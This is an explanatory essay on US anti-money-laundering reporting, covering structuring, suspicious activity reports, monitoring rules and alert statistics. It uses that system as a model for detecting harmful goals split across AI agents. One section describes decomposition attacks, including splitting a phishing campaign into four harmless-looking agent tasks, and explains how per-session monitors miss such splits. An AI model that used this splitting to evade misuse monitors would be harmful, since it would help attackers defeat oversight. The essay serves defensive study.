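# Anti-money-laundering red flags and information sharing as a model for detecting schemes split across AI agents

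## Split schemes and the anti-money-laundering reporting system

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look lawful. Suppose a drug dealer in the United States has $90,000 in cash and needs to get it into the banking system. A single deposit of that size triggers an automatic report to the government, so the dealer divides the cash into ten sums of $9,000 and gives two to each of five people. Each person uses a different bank and deposits one sum on Monday and the other on Thursday. No bank receives more than $9,000 on either day, an amount a busy restaurant might deposit after a weekend. The deposits are criminal because they are part of a single plan, which no teller can see.

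A split scheme is an unlawful plan whose pieces each look lawful to whoever handles them. Governments have been trying to detect financial schemes of this kind for more than fifty years. They require each bank to report activity that matches warning signs, and they let banks share what they know. AI developers may be able to learn from this experience, because a user can likewise divide a harmful goal into harmless-looking tasks and give them to separate AI agents.

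### Structuring, red flags and the two reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports and gives investigators access to them. Its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* divides laundering into three steps. In placement, dirty money enters the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it around, often through many accounts, to make it hard to trace. In integration, further transactions bring it back looking clean. The ten deposits belong to placement, when the criminal still has a large amount of cash to explain.

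Structuring means breaking up cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. When several people do it together, it is also called smurfing. The legal definition appears in *Appendix G* of the manual that US bank regulators publish through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). It covers any amount of cash, any number of banks and any number of days, whether people act alone or for others. The deposits are an offence if their purpose is to evade the cash report. The dealer's ten deposits therefore count as structuring, although no bank takes in more than $10,000 on any day.

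A bank teller cannot easily tell a customer's purpose. The same appendix gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday. FFIEC tells banks not to assume structuring from this alone, but to review the account's history and what else they know about the customer before judging. Two deposits just under the reporting threshold are a red flag, meaning a listed pattern or fact that should prompt a closer look but does not prove an offence.

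US banks file two main kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank must file when a person's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a business day, whether or not anything seems wrong. Under the rules in FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, the bank treats all its domestic branches as one bank and adds together transactions, including those at cash machines, that it knows are by or for the same person. It has 15 days to file.

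The suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on the bank's judgement. According to FinCEN, a bank must file one on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering or another crime, or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The same standard applies to transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose, or are out of character for the customer, when the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The report is confidential, and the bank may not tell the customer about it. Each of the dealer's deposits is large enough to require a report if anyone at the bank becomes suspicious.

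Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, a national body that receives and analyses reports of suspicious activity. The American unit is FinCEN. The Egmont Group, the international network of these units, has 182 members.

Congress and the Treasury built the American system in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 introduced the automatic cash reports. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made laundering a federal crime and prohibited structuring. A 1992 statute let the Treasury require reports of suspicious activity, and the single system for these reports (SARs) opened in April 1996. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended anti-money-laundering duties across the financial industry and, in Section 314(b), protected banks from liability for sharing suspicions with one another.

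### Why a fixed threshold invited splitting

When a reporting threshold is public, launderers know how small to make each transaction to avoid a report. *The Cash Connection*, a 1984 report by the President's Commission on Organized Crime, describes Luis Pinto, who took part in a cocaine ring and banked at People's Liberty Bank in Covington, Kentucky. Pinto often deposited close to $300,000 in cash at a time, then withdrew $10,000 from each of several branches in a single day. The reporting rule covered only sums of more than $10,000, so it did not apply to these withdrawals. The bank never alerted the police.

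A larger gap in the law at the time was that laundering was not yet a crime in itself. The President's Commission on Organized Crime pointed out that prosecutors could not charge a launderer who obeyed the reporting rules unless they could prove a violation of another federal law. The number of currency transaction reports grew from 121,000 in 1979 to 535,000 in 1983, and the commission compared them to a growing haystack in which investigators had to find the needles. The threshold thus let careful criminals pass and produced a mass of reports about everyone else.

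The Treasury first responded in 1987 by requiring banks to add up related cash transactions, according to the history of the rules in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This addressed Pinto's method, because same-day withdrawals at several branches now counted as one. But *Money Laundering* (1990), a lawyers' article on the early rules, noted that a smurfer could still get around them by keeping to $10,000 or less each day. A bank also doesn't have to count cash that a customer deposits at another bank, and the dealer with $90,000 uses both gaps.

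Changing the reporting threshold would not close these gaps, because the dealer could stay within any fixed threshold by splitting the money into enough deposits. Reports cover only sums above the threshold, so lowering it to $5,000 would mean that the dealer needed eighteen deposits instead of ten, and banks would report far more innocent customers. Current proposals would raise the threshold instead. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; GAO put the equivalent in 2023 at about $72,880. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise the cash threshold to $30,000. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department might raise the thresholds for both CTRs and SARs, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). There are decent reasons to raise the cash threshold,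 since GAO calculated that full adjustment for inflation would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. But the dealer would then need only three deposits at $30,000, or two at $72,880.

A duty to report suspicion has no such threshold to stay under, apart from its low $5,000 floor. FinCEN's *First Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System* (1998) gives two official reasons for the duty. Bank staff are better placed than government officials to notice when a transaction makes no commercial sense, and cash reports alone were neither adequate nor worth what they cost. Banks had already been reporting suspicions for years, either by ticking a box on the CTR or by sending copies of a criminal referral form to their regulator and several law enforcement agencies. In 1995 they ticked the box about 150,000 times and sent between 40,000 and 60,000 referral forms.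 Nobody could tell how many of these were duplicates, because there was no central electronic file. The 1996 system replaced both methods with one form, one collection point and one database.

The drawback of this vagueness is that banks and honest customers, like launderers, cannot tell exactly what will draw a report.

The early SARs give some idea of what this kind of duty detects. Of the 109,887 reports from the first eighteen months, about 21,000 described customers who tried to change the amount of a transaction after learning that it would require a record or a report. One customer, who gave her occupation as "housewife", made 94 cash deposits over two years, most of them slightly under $10,000, for a total of $637,000. In another case, three people, none of them the account holder, deposited a combined total of more than $10,000 at different branches of one bank in less than an hour.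 These detections are useful, but in each case a single bank had all the relevant information. FinCEN also warned that even very convoluted transactions sometimes have nothing to do with laundering.

### What each actor can see

The dealer knows the whole plan, but the five depositors may each know only their own part. A teller sees one customer and one sum of cash, and hears whatever the customer says. The teller's bank can also see activity at all its branches, the account's history, and the customer's other accounts at the bank. In the $90,000 case, the bank sees two deposits of $9,000, made three days apart. It might reasonably investigate them and just as reasonably find nothing, and it cannot see the deposits at the other four banks unless they share information.

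FinCEN is the first point in the chain where records from different banks are combined. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send it reports, including 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, but it does not receive the underlying transactions. The ten deposits produce no CTR, so if none of the five banks finds them suspicious, FinCEN's database holds nothing about them and analysis there cannot reconstruct the plan.

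Investigators can search the database directly, and 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool in the 2025 fiscal year. Investigators also have sources that banks lack, such as informants, records of earlier arrests and the files of other cases. The court comes last and sees the most, because prosecutors have by then assembled the evidence about the deposits and the people involved. Prosecutors must still prove that the deposits were meant to evade the report. A series of deposits under $10,000 is evidence of such a plan, but a defendant can offer another explanation for it.

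A 1997 theft shows how the chain works. In October, $17 million was stolen from the Loomis Fargo security company's vault in Charlotte, North Carolina, and an employee, David Scott Ghantt, disappeared. Two days later, Ghantt's associates began making large cash deposits at several banks. One of them asked a teller how much she could deposit before the bank had to file a form, and told the teller not to worry because the money was not from drugs. The bank filed a SAR. The same woman took $200,000 in cash to a second bank and asked for a bank check. That bank refused and also filed a SAR. FBI agents in Charlotte, who checked the database every day, combined the reports with an informant's account of extravagant purchases. Seven accomplices were soon arrested, and Ghantt was in custody by March 1998.

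FinCEN chose this case to show how useful the reports are, and it does show how one database can bring together separate suspicions from two banks. But it is weak evidence that the reports would expose less obvious schemes, because the FBI already knew about the theft and had a suspect whose associates it could look up. One of the depositors had also drawn attention to herself at the bank counter. Investigators would have none of this help with ten unremarkable deposits of $9,000 from a crime that nobody had reported.

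### The same problem with AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes text or uses a tool such as email or a web browser, then reads the result and continues. A user can divide an unlawful goal among agents much as the dealer divides cash. Someone who wants to steal the passwords of a company's staff could give four agents tasks that honest businesses also request. The first could list the employees and their roles, the second could draft a polite notice about a new payroll system, the third could build a login page in the company's colours, and the fourth could write a script that mails a notice to a list of addresses.

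Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful intent *h* into sub-requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that are enough to accomplish *h* together but not individually. The 582 harmful examples in their test set, taken from an earlier dataset, have between three and thirteen sub-requests each, with a median of seven. The definition applies to the dealer's deposits with little change, because the ten together place $90,000 in the banks and no single deposit does.

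In those 582 examples, one user sends every piece to one agent in one conversation, so a monitor (a second system that reads the exchange and flags harm) can read all of them. The banking equivalent is a customer making all ten deposits at the same window. The dealer's plan is closer to a harder case, in which the pieces go to separate agents in separate sessions, under several user accounts or at several AI companies. A monitor that reads one conversation then sees only one piece.

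The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Money laundering | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Transaction | Task |
| Teller | Single agent or session |
| Account | User account |
| Bank | AI company |
| Financial intelligence unit | No settled equivalent |

The conspicuous gap is in the last row. AI companies have no established central body to which they can report suspicions, and where an analyst might compare reports from different companies.

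Two parts of the comparison need to be tested. A suspicion rule that each agent applies alone can work only if single tasks contain signs that are worth acting on and rare enough among honest users. Pooling records from different sessions, accounts and companies can work only if the combined records reveal a plan.

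## How a bank turns a red flag into a suspicious activity report

Turning a red flag into a SAR usually involves software, an analyst and a person with the authority to file. In an invented example, a customer opens two accounts at one bank, one personal and one for his one-man landscaping company, and tells the bank to expect about $3,000 a month in cash. In May he deposits $9,000 in cash on days 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, using three branches and both accounts. The $54,000 comes from selling drugs. He never deposits more than $10,000 in a day, so the bank files no CTR.

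*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the section on suspicious activity reports (SARs) in FFIEC's Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) examination manual, divides a bank's work into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file, completing and filing the report, and watching for further activity. A large bank may have a department for each part, while at a small bank the same employee may read the monitoring reports, research the customer and write the SAR. FFIEC acknowledges that no bank can detect and report all the illicit activity that passes through it.

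### The customer's profile

The process begins when a customer opens an account. The bank checks who he is, asks what the account is for and records what activity to expect. This gives the bank a customer number it can use to link all his accounts, and a profile it can compare with his later transactions.

The profile depends heavily on what the customer says. If the landscaper had claimed to run a busy restaurant that takes $60,000 a month in cash, his six deposits would look normal. A bank can also go wrong by relying on a customer's past behaviour. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business, which should withdraw cash to pay the people whose checks it cashes. Large cash deposits would be odd for such a business, even if it had made them for years.

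When the customer is a company, the bank also needs to know its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A 2016 rule made banks identify and verify these people every time the company opened another account. FinCEN ended the repeat checks with an order of February 13, 2026, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026). Banks had long asked for this because the old rule applied even when nothing suggested that the ownership had changed, though the repeat checks also gave them a chance to notice a new owner.

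In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into its regulations. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would also specify what a bank must find out about each owner and state expressly that the bank may ask for more. Comments close on January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an August 2026 rule that permanently exempts American companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, which makes the bank's own records of those owners more important.

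### Red flags that fit ordinary customers

The examiners' manual also lists more than a hundred warning signs in FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*. Many of them fit innocent people too.

| Red flag, in FFIEC's words | An ordinary customer who matches it |
|---|---|
| "A customer's home or business telephone is disconnected." | Someone who has changed phone companies |
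| "Customer uses a personal account for business purposes." | A freelance translator |
| "Persons involved in currency transactions share an address or phone number" | A married couple |
| "Customer makes high-value transactions not commensurate with the customer's known incomes." | Someone who has inherited a house and sold it |
| "Currency is deposited or withdrawn in amounts just below identification or reporting thresholds." | A restaurant with steady takings |

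The FFIEC warns that a red flag "is not by itself evidence of criminal activity". A bank that reported every match would report a large share of its customers.

A few entries are much stronger evidence. Hardly any honest customer "tries to persuade a bank employee not to file required reports", for instance. Such a request reveals the customer's purpose, which determines whether a series of deposits is structuring. But this kind of flag detects only careless launderers, because a careful one has no reason to mention reports to bank staff.

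The landscaper's deposits match several red flags. They are just below the reporting threshold, they are spread across branches, and they don't fit his business. No teller sees all of this, so the bank needs some way to compare the deposits.

### Monitoring rules and scores

Some cases start when an employee notices something, and others start with a request from investigators. The FFIEC advises banks to review a customer's account after receiving a grand jury subpoena about that customer, though the subpoena does not by itself require a SAR. At least in large banks, software does most of the routine searching by scanning transactions and producing alerts.

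The simplest software prints lists for staff to read. FFIEC describes one filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another for small deposits, such as $3,000 each, that add up to about $30,000 over 15 days. More complex systems apply many rules at once and use different rules for different kinds of customer.

The following structuring rule is invented, but it closely resembles those examples. The software runs it each time a customer deposits cash, with *t* as the day of that deposit:

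1. Take all cash deposits that carry the customer's number, at any branch and into any account, from day *t* and the nine days before it.
2. Keep those of at least $8,000 and at most $10,000.
3. Count them (*n*) and add them up (*S*).
4. If *n* ≥ 3, create an alert that lists the deposits and gives *S*. Otherwise do nothing.

This rule requires three deposits of $8,000 or more, so every alert covers at least $24,000. We can test the rule on three customers: the landscaper, an honest restaurant owner who deposits $8,500 every Monday and Thursday, and a launderer who makes the same six deposits as the landscaper, on the same days, but makes two at each of three banks.

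| Customer | Qualifying deposits in ten days | Highest count at any one bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscaper, one bank | Six of $9,000 | 6 | Alert on day 5 |
| Restaurant owner, one bank | Three of $8,500 | 3 | Alert on day 8 |
| Launderer, three banks | Six of $9,000 | 2 | No alert |

The rule gives the right answer for one customer out of three. The restaurant owner's case gets worse with time because every deposit after the second completes a new set of three and triggers another alert. In the first year, 104 deposits would produce 102 alerts. The bank will soon exempt the restaurant or raise its limits to reduce the alerts, and a launderer who owns a restaurant would then benefit from the same change.

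Scores can help here. FFIEC describes adaptive systems that compare a customer with their own history or with a group of similar customers. In a very simple version, the score is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much the group's members usually differ from that average):

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the customer's cash deposits for the month, *μ* is the average for similar businesses and *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose small landscapers average $3,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000. The landscaper's $54,000 then scores 25.5. If restaurants of a similar size average $65,000 with a standard deviation of $15,000, the restaurant owner's $74,000 or so scores 0.6, and a bank that requires a high score as well as a match with the rule would not flag the owner. The score is reliable only if the customer's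 profile is accurate. The third launderer deposits only $18,000 at each bank, which scores 7.5 if he says he is a landscaper but is below average if he says he runs a restaurant.

A bank can also tighten the rule. The landscaper could avoid it by depositing $7,900 at a time. Lowering the bottom of the range to $7,000 would catch him again, but would also flag more shops. Requiring two deposits instead of three would expose the third launderer at all three banks, until he switched to six. It would also flag the customer in FFIEC's example who makes two deposits of $9,900.

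Monitoring most easily goes wrong when these settings are poorly chosen. FFIEC describes a bank that discovers its structuring filter responds only to daily cash above $10,000, which makes it nearly useless against people who deliberately stay below that figure. A bank can also be tempted to choose settings that produce no more alerts than its staff can handle, but FFIEC tells examiners that existing staffing levels alone should not determine the number of alerts.

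### Why the count stops at the edge of the bank

The software can add up the landscaper's deposits because all six carry his customer number, whichever branch and account he used. FFIEC says cash transactions can also be grouped by customer name or tax identification number. The launderer gets a new customer number at a second bank. His tax number stays the same, but neither bank can search the other's records. If the three banks put their cash deposits into one table and grouped them by tax number, the same rule would produce an alert on day 5.

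So combining the banks' records would be enough to detect a launderer who uses his own name. The drug dealer with $90,000 and five helpers is harder to catch. Each helper makes two deposits at one bank, so the rule produces no alert at any of the five banks, and a combined table would still show five people with two deposits each. Software would have to connect the helpers by something else, perhaps a shared phone number or matching days and amounts, but honest customers share those too.

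According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with the federal bank regulators, the crime of structuring can span several institutions, but a bank's duty to report covers only transactions "conducted or attempted by, at, or through the bank" or an affiliate. The launderer with three banks may therefore commit a crime while each bank meets its obligations. The banks could share information under Section 314(b), but none of them has noticed anything to ask about.

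An AI company can use the user account as a bank uses the customer number, since software can group all sessions under one account. If the company does not verify its users' identities, it loses the link between a user's activities once that user opens a second account, which is sooner than a bank would lose it.

### From an alert to a decision

The landscaper's alert goes to an analyst, who can look at his accounts, his profile and outside sources such as news searches. By the time the analyst opens the alert, the landscaper has made all six deposits, which total eighteen times the monthly cash he told the bank to expect. The analyst finds no new contracts or equipment sales that might explain them, opens a case and recommends filing a report. The analyst closes the restaurant owner's alert in a few minutes because the deposits match the profile and the size of the business.

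Analysts can fail at this stage because they have too many alerts or too little experience. Another risk arises when a bank handles fraud and money laundering in separate departments. FFIEC wants the two departments to keep communicating, since each may hold information the other needs.

One person or a committee then decides whether to file. For transactions totalling at least $5,000, the bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if transactions of that size are out of character for the customer or have no apparent lawful purpose, and it can find no reasonable explanation for them.

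Separate rules cover known or suspected crimes more generally. A bank must report abuse by its own insiders at any amount. It must report other crimes involving at least $5,000 if it can identify a suspect, or at least $25,000 if it cannot.

This standard is easy to meet. A bank can have "reason to suspect" even if its staff never became suspicious, as long as the facts in its files should have made them so. Activity can meet the test merely because it lacks a reasonable explanation, even if the bank has no particular crime in mind. FFIEC also says the bank does not have to investigate or confirm the crime, which is law enforcement's job.

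But in October 2025 FinCEN said that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a customer makes one or more transactions at or near $10,000. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer means to evade the cash report. FinCEN added that a bank's programme should still be able to detect structuring, so the bank can keep its alert rule. An alert alone does not justify a report, however, which is the right result for the restaurant owner.

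The landscaper told the bank to expect far less cash than he deposited, he used three branches in ten days without any obvious need, and the analyst found no explanation. Together with the amounts, these facts give the bank reason to suspect structuring, and the deposits are out of character in any case, so the bank should file a suspicious activity report.

Other cases will be less clear, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Examiners should look mainly at whether the bank has a sound process for making it. If the bank followed that process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

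In its October 2025 answers, FinCEN also said that banks are not required to document decisions not to file, though the examiners' manual had said they should, with specific reasons. If a bank wants to keep a record, a short statement is enough in most cases. This saves a good deal of paperwork on legitimate businesses such as restaurants, but it may make split schemes harder to detect. If an analyst dismisses a weak suspicion in March and leaves no note, a colleague who finds a second weak suspicion in August may never learn of the first.

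### The narrative, the deadline and the next report

The SAR form has boxes for facts such as names, dates and types of activity, and a narrative section where the bank explains what happened and why it seems suspicious. For the landscaper, a useful narrative would list the six deposits, the branches and the accounts, and contrast them with the $3,000 a month he led the bank to expect. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of transactions, but it may not write only "see attachment" in the narrative. FinCEN also asks banks to include certain key terms in the narrative when they report activity that its alerts describe.

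A poor narrative can waste the earlier work. If the bank writes only that a customer made several cash deposits, an investigator cannot tell him from the restaurant owner. FFIEC notes that the narrative is the only part of the form that summarises the suspicious activity, and that an incomplete or disorganised one can make further analysis difficult or impossible.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. The period begins when the bank, after an appropriate review, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity meets the legal test, not when the alert appears. The review must be completed in a "reasonable" time, but the rules don't specify how long that is. If the analyst needs three weeks to conclude that the landscaper's deposits are suspicious, the bank can lawfully file more than seven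 weeks after the alert. Investigators therefore usually learn about the activity after the money has entered the account, and perhaps after it has left. In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still under way, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately.

Federal law prevents a customer from successfully suing a bank or its staff for filing a report or for not telling the customer about it, whether the claim rests on federal law, state law or a contract. This protection also covers voluntary reports below the $5,000 threshold. It removes one reason for a bank to hold back, but it does not discourage the bank from filing on the restaurant owner as well.

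Filing a SAR does not oblige the bank to close the account. Investigators sometimes want the account kept open so they can watch it. The bank should ask for that request in writing, but the decision is still its own. The bank's duties after filing used to be less clear. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many people came to treat the suggestion as a duty to review every reported customer again.

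FinCEN rejected that reading in October 2025. A bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed. A bank can still choose the old schedule. If it detects the activity on day 0 and files on day 30, the next review period ends on day 120 and the next report is due by day 150. The main risk in dropping the separate review is that the ordinary rules could miss a customer who changes his method. If the landscaper starts depositing $7,900 at a time, the invented structuring rule won't flag him again, although the bank already has reason to watch him.

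### What the bank may tell the customer

A bank may not tell the customer or anyone else involved in the transaction about a SAR, or disclose any information that would reveal whether one exists. If a party to a private lawsuit subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN and its regulator. The bank may share a SAR with its head office and with affiliates that are subject to SAR rules. But a US bank may not share one with its own foreign branches, because the law treats them as foreign banks.

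FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the federal bank regulators also signed, gives the reasons for this secrecy. Disclosure could damage investigations by warning suspects, make banks reluctant to file, and endanger the people who file.

Banks had asked how much they could say to a customer while looking into possible fraud. The answer in the September 2026 statement is fairly generous, though it does not change the law. A bank must keep the SAR itself secret, but not the underlying facts, transactions and documents. It may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, and may say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud. It may also warn a customer who might be moving money for criminals without knowing it. FinCEN accepts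 that a customer who knows the rules may guess from such a conversation that a SAR exists, but discussing the facts is still lawful as long as the bank does not reveal the report.

Asking a customer about flagged activity is often the easiest way to tell whether they are honest or a criminal. The restaurant owner can quickly explain the deposits and produce the till receipts. But asking the landscaper alerts him to the bank's suspicion, and he may invent a contract or take the rest of his money elsewhere.

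The statement also matters for schemes that cross banks. A bank can discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with another bank without breaching SAR secrecy, but it cannot say that it has filed a SAR unless the two are preparing a joint report. The second bank can therefore learn about the transactions but not that the first bank found them suspicious enough to report, which might be more useful to know.

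### The move to risk-based programmes

All these steps belong to the anti-money-laundering programme that every bank must have. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed rewriting the programme rules (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Under the proposal, a bank would need internal policies and controls based on an assessment of its risks, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and continuing staff training. It would have to give more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones.

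The proposal separates the design of a programme from its day-to-day operation. FinCEN would generally take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed programme only if the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. Other federal supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action of their own. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider, among other things, whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its programme works. Banks file so many SARs partly because they fear penalties for missing one, and under the proposal as written, an occasional miss would matter less.

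Three other bank regulators made a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7, according to Morrison Foerster. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026. If FinCEN adopts its proposal unchanged, the final rule would take effect twelve months after it is issued, according to the consulting firm K2 Integrity (2026), so banks would not have to follow it before December 2027.

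Spending less time on low-risk customers makes sense for restaurants, and an analyst who closes fewer pointless alerts has more time to spend on the landscaper. But a split scheme can make every participant look low-risk. The dealer's five helpers may be ordinary people with modest accounts and two deposits each, and a risk-based programme would examine such customers least.

The same objection applies to another idea the Treasury is considering. PYMNTS reports that Bessent has suggested higher thresholds for SARs and CTRs might depend on how long a bank has known the customer. That would give the dealer a reason to recruit helpers who have banked at the same branch for twenty years, although a long relationship is probably a decent sign of honesty on average and small banks would welcome the relief.

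FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold for money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in parts of the southwest border area. Morrison Foerster reports that these businesses must file currency transaction reports (CTRs) on cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 under an order that FinCEN reissued on September 2, 2026, and that runs until March 1, 2027. FinCEN narrowed the order's coverage in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular zip codes, so a customer may be able to avoid the lower threshold just by driving to a nearby zip code that the order doesn't cover.

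## How many alerts and reports lead to investigations and convictions

Nearly all of a bank's customers are honest, so even an accurate monitoring system flags far more honest customers than launderers. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, launderers use 1,000 of them, and its software flags 80% of the launderers' accounts and 2% of the rest. The software correctly flags 800 accounts and wrongly flags 19,980, so only 3.8% of the 20,780 alerts concern a launderer.

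### The arithmetic of rare events

Let *π* be the share of accounts that are illicit, *s* the catch rate (the share of illicit accounts that the software flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent accounts that it flags). Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are truly illicit, is then:

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both illicit and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged. In the example, *π* is 0.1%, so innocent accounts outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1, and even a small *f* produces many alerts on innocent accounts.

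| Settings | Launderers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 80%, *f* = 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.9% |
| Half the false-alarm rate: *f* = 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Perfect catch rate: *s* = 100%, *f* = 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| Narrower rule: *s* = 40%, *f* = 0.2% | 400 | 1,998 | 16.7% |

Halving the false-alarm rate almost doubles precision, while catching every launderer barely changes it. The bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.08%, or about one honest account in 1,250, for half of its alerts to be correct. Narrowing the rule is the easiest way to get closer to that rate, but a narrower rule also misses more launderers. The rule in the last row has more than four times the precision of the original, but it misses 600 of the 1,000 launderers instead of 200.

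Splitting a scheme lowers the catch rate. If a launderer divides the money so finely that each account looks like any other, the software flags those accounts no more often than honest ones. Then *s* equals *f*, and the formula reduces to precision = *π*. With both rates at 2%, the bank gets 20,000 alerts, of which 20 concern launderers. That is one in a thousand, the same share it would find by picking customers at random.

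Analyst review can raise precision a great deal. Suppose that in the original example analysts dismiss 95% of the false alerts and pass on 90% of the correct ones. The alerts they pass on cover 720 launderers and 999 innocent customers, a precision of 42%. The bank has to pay for 20,780 reviews, and it misses another 80 launderers whose alerts the analysts dismissed.

### Where "95% false positives" comes from

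People in the industry often say that 95% of anti-money-laundering alerts are false positives. The trade magazine Retail Banker International, for instance, gives this estimate for traditional systems. The industry calls this share the "false positive rate", and it equals 100% minus precision. It is different from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest customers that banks flag. In the example above, the software has a false-alarm rate of 2%, but 96% of its alerts are false.

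The 95% figure doesn't seem to have a single source. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) gives a range of about 70% to 95%, drawing on publications by the consulting firms EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, the oldest of them a PwC paper from 2010. Most of Redhead's interviewees put the figure at 80% to 90%. Some of the firms behind the published estimates sell advice on fixing the problem.

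Redhead defines a false positive as an alert that the bank's own investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. Those investigators may be wrong, and they seldom find out. When a bank misses a fraud, the victim complains, but "launderers don't leave a calling card", one specialist told Redhead. The industry's false-positive figure therefore measures how often analysts disagree with the software, and nobody knows how many launderers are among the alerts they dismiss.

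Banks also track what share of alerts lead to a report. Redhead's interviewees mostly put it at 2% to 10%, but EY's figures varied widely by type of business, from 14% in retail banking to 0.2% in capital markets. Alerts raised by bank staff led to a report far more often, an estimated 50% to 60% of the time. Several law enforcement officers and regulators told Redhead that these reports were also more useful because they contained more detail. An employee who talks to the customer has information that a list of transactions lacks. But employees probably raise only what already seems odd to them, so they could have a high success rate and still miss most launderers.

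The share of alerts that end in a report is a poor target because a bank can raise it by filing reports on weaker suspicions, without detecting anything new. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, lists this share among the measures that banks use to judge their monitoring.

### From 16 million alerts to 640,000 reports

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 member banks with at least about $50 billion in assets each, has some of the most detailed public figures on American banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). They employed over 14,000 people to comply with the anti-money-laundering rules and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. The institute represents large banks and was arguing that the reporting rules were outdated, so it had an interest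 in showing wasted effort.

Thirteen of the banks filed a SAR in an average of 42% of the cases their analysts opened, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about the paperwork that SARs require.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | |
| Cases opened | about 1.5 million (estimated from the 42%) | about 10% |
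| SARs filed | about 640,000 | 42% |
| SARs followed up by investigators | about 26,000 (estimated from the 4% median) | 4% |

About 40 of every thousand alerts led to a SAR, and one or two led to a call from an investigator. Most of the rest were dismissed before a case was opened. Analysts should expect to dismiss most alerts when the events they are looking for are rare.

The estimates are rough. FinCEN points out that the alerts in the study concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud, which makes alerts seem to lead to SARs more often than they did. Several alerts can also go into one SAR, which has the opposite effect.

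The estimate in the last row is the weakest. The 4% is a median across only those banks that record inquiries from law enforcement, and a median gives a small filer the same weight as a huge one. In 2019, ten companies (six banks and four money services businesses) filed nearly half of all SARs in the country. If investigators followed up 1% or 8% of the largest banks' reports instead of 4%, the true total would be very different from 26,000.

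A follow-up inquiry is also an imperfect sign that a report was useful. Investigators can learn what they need from a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the 4% figure understates how many reports they use. It may also overstate how many reports help an investigation, since many inquiries must turn up nothing useful.

The Bank Policy Institute found a similar pattern among the 2.36 million customers the banks had rated "high risk". The banks filed SARs on a median of about 6% of these customers, and investigators followed up on 0.3%. Among banks that recorded alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, and 3,545 structuring SARs led to an inquiry.

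These figures are nine years old, but Redhead's later interviews suggest that the share of alerts ending in a report has not changed much. There is less evidence about the share of SARs that investigators follow up, because FinCEN's recent annual reviews instead give the number of searches, arrests and convictions. To estimate how many cases all filers reviewed in 2019, FinCEN used the institute's 42% and arrived at 5.6 million.

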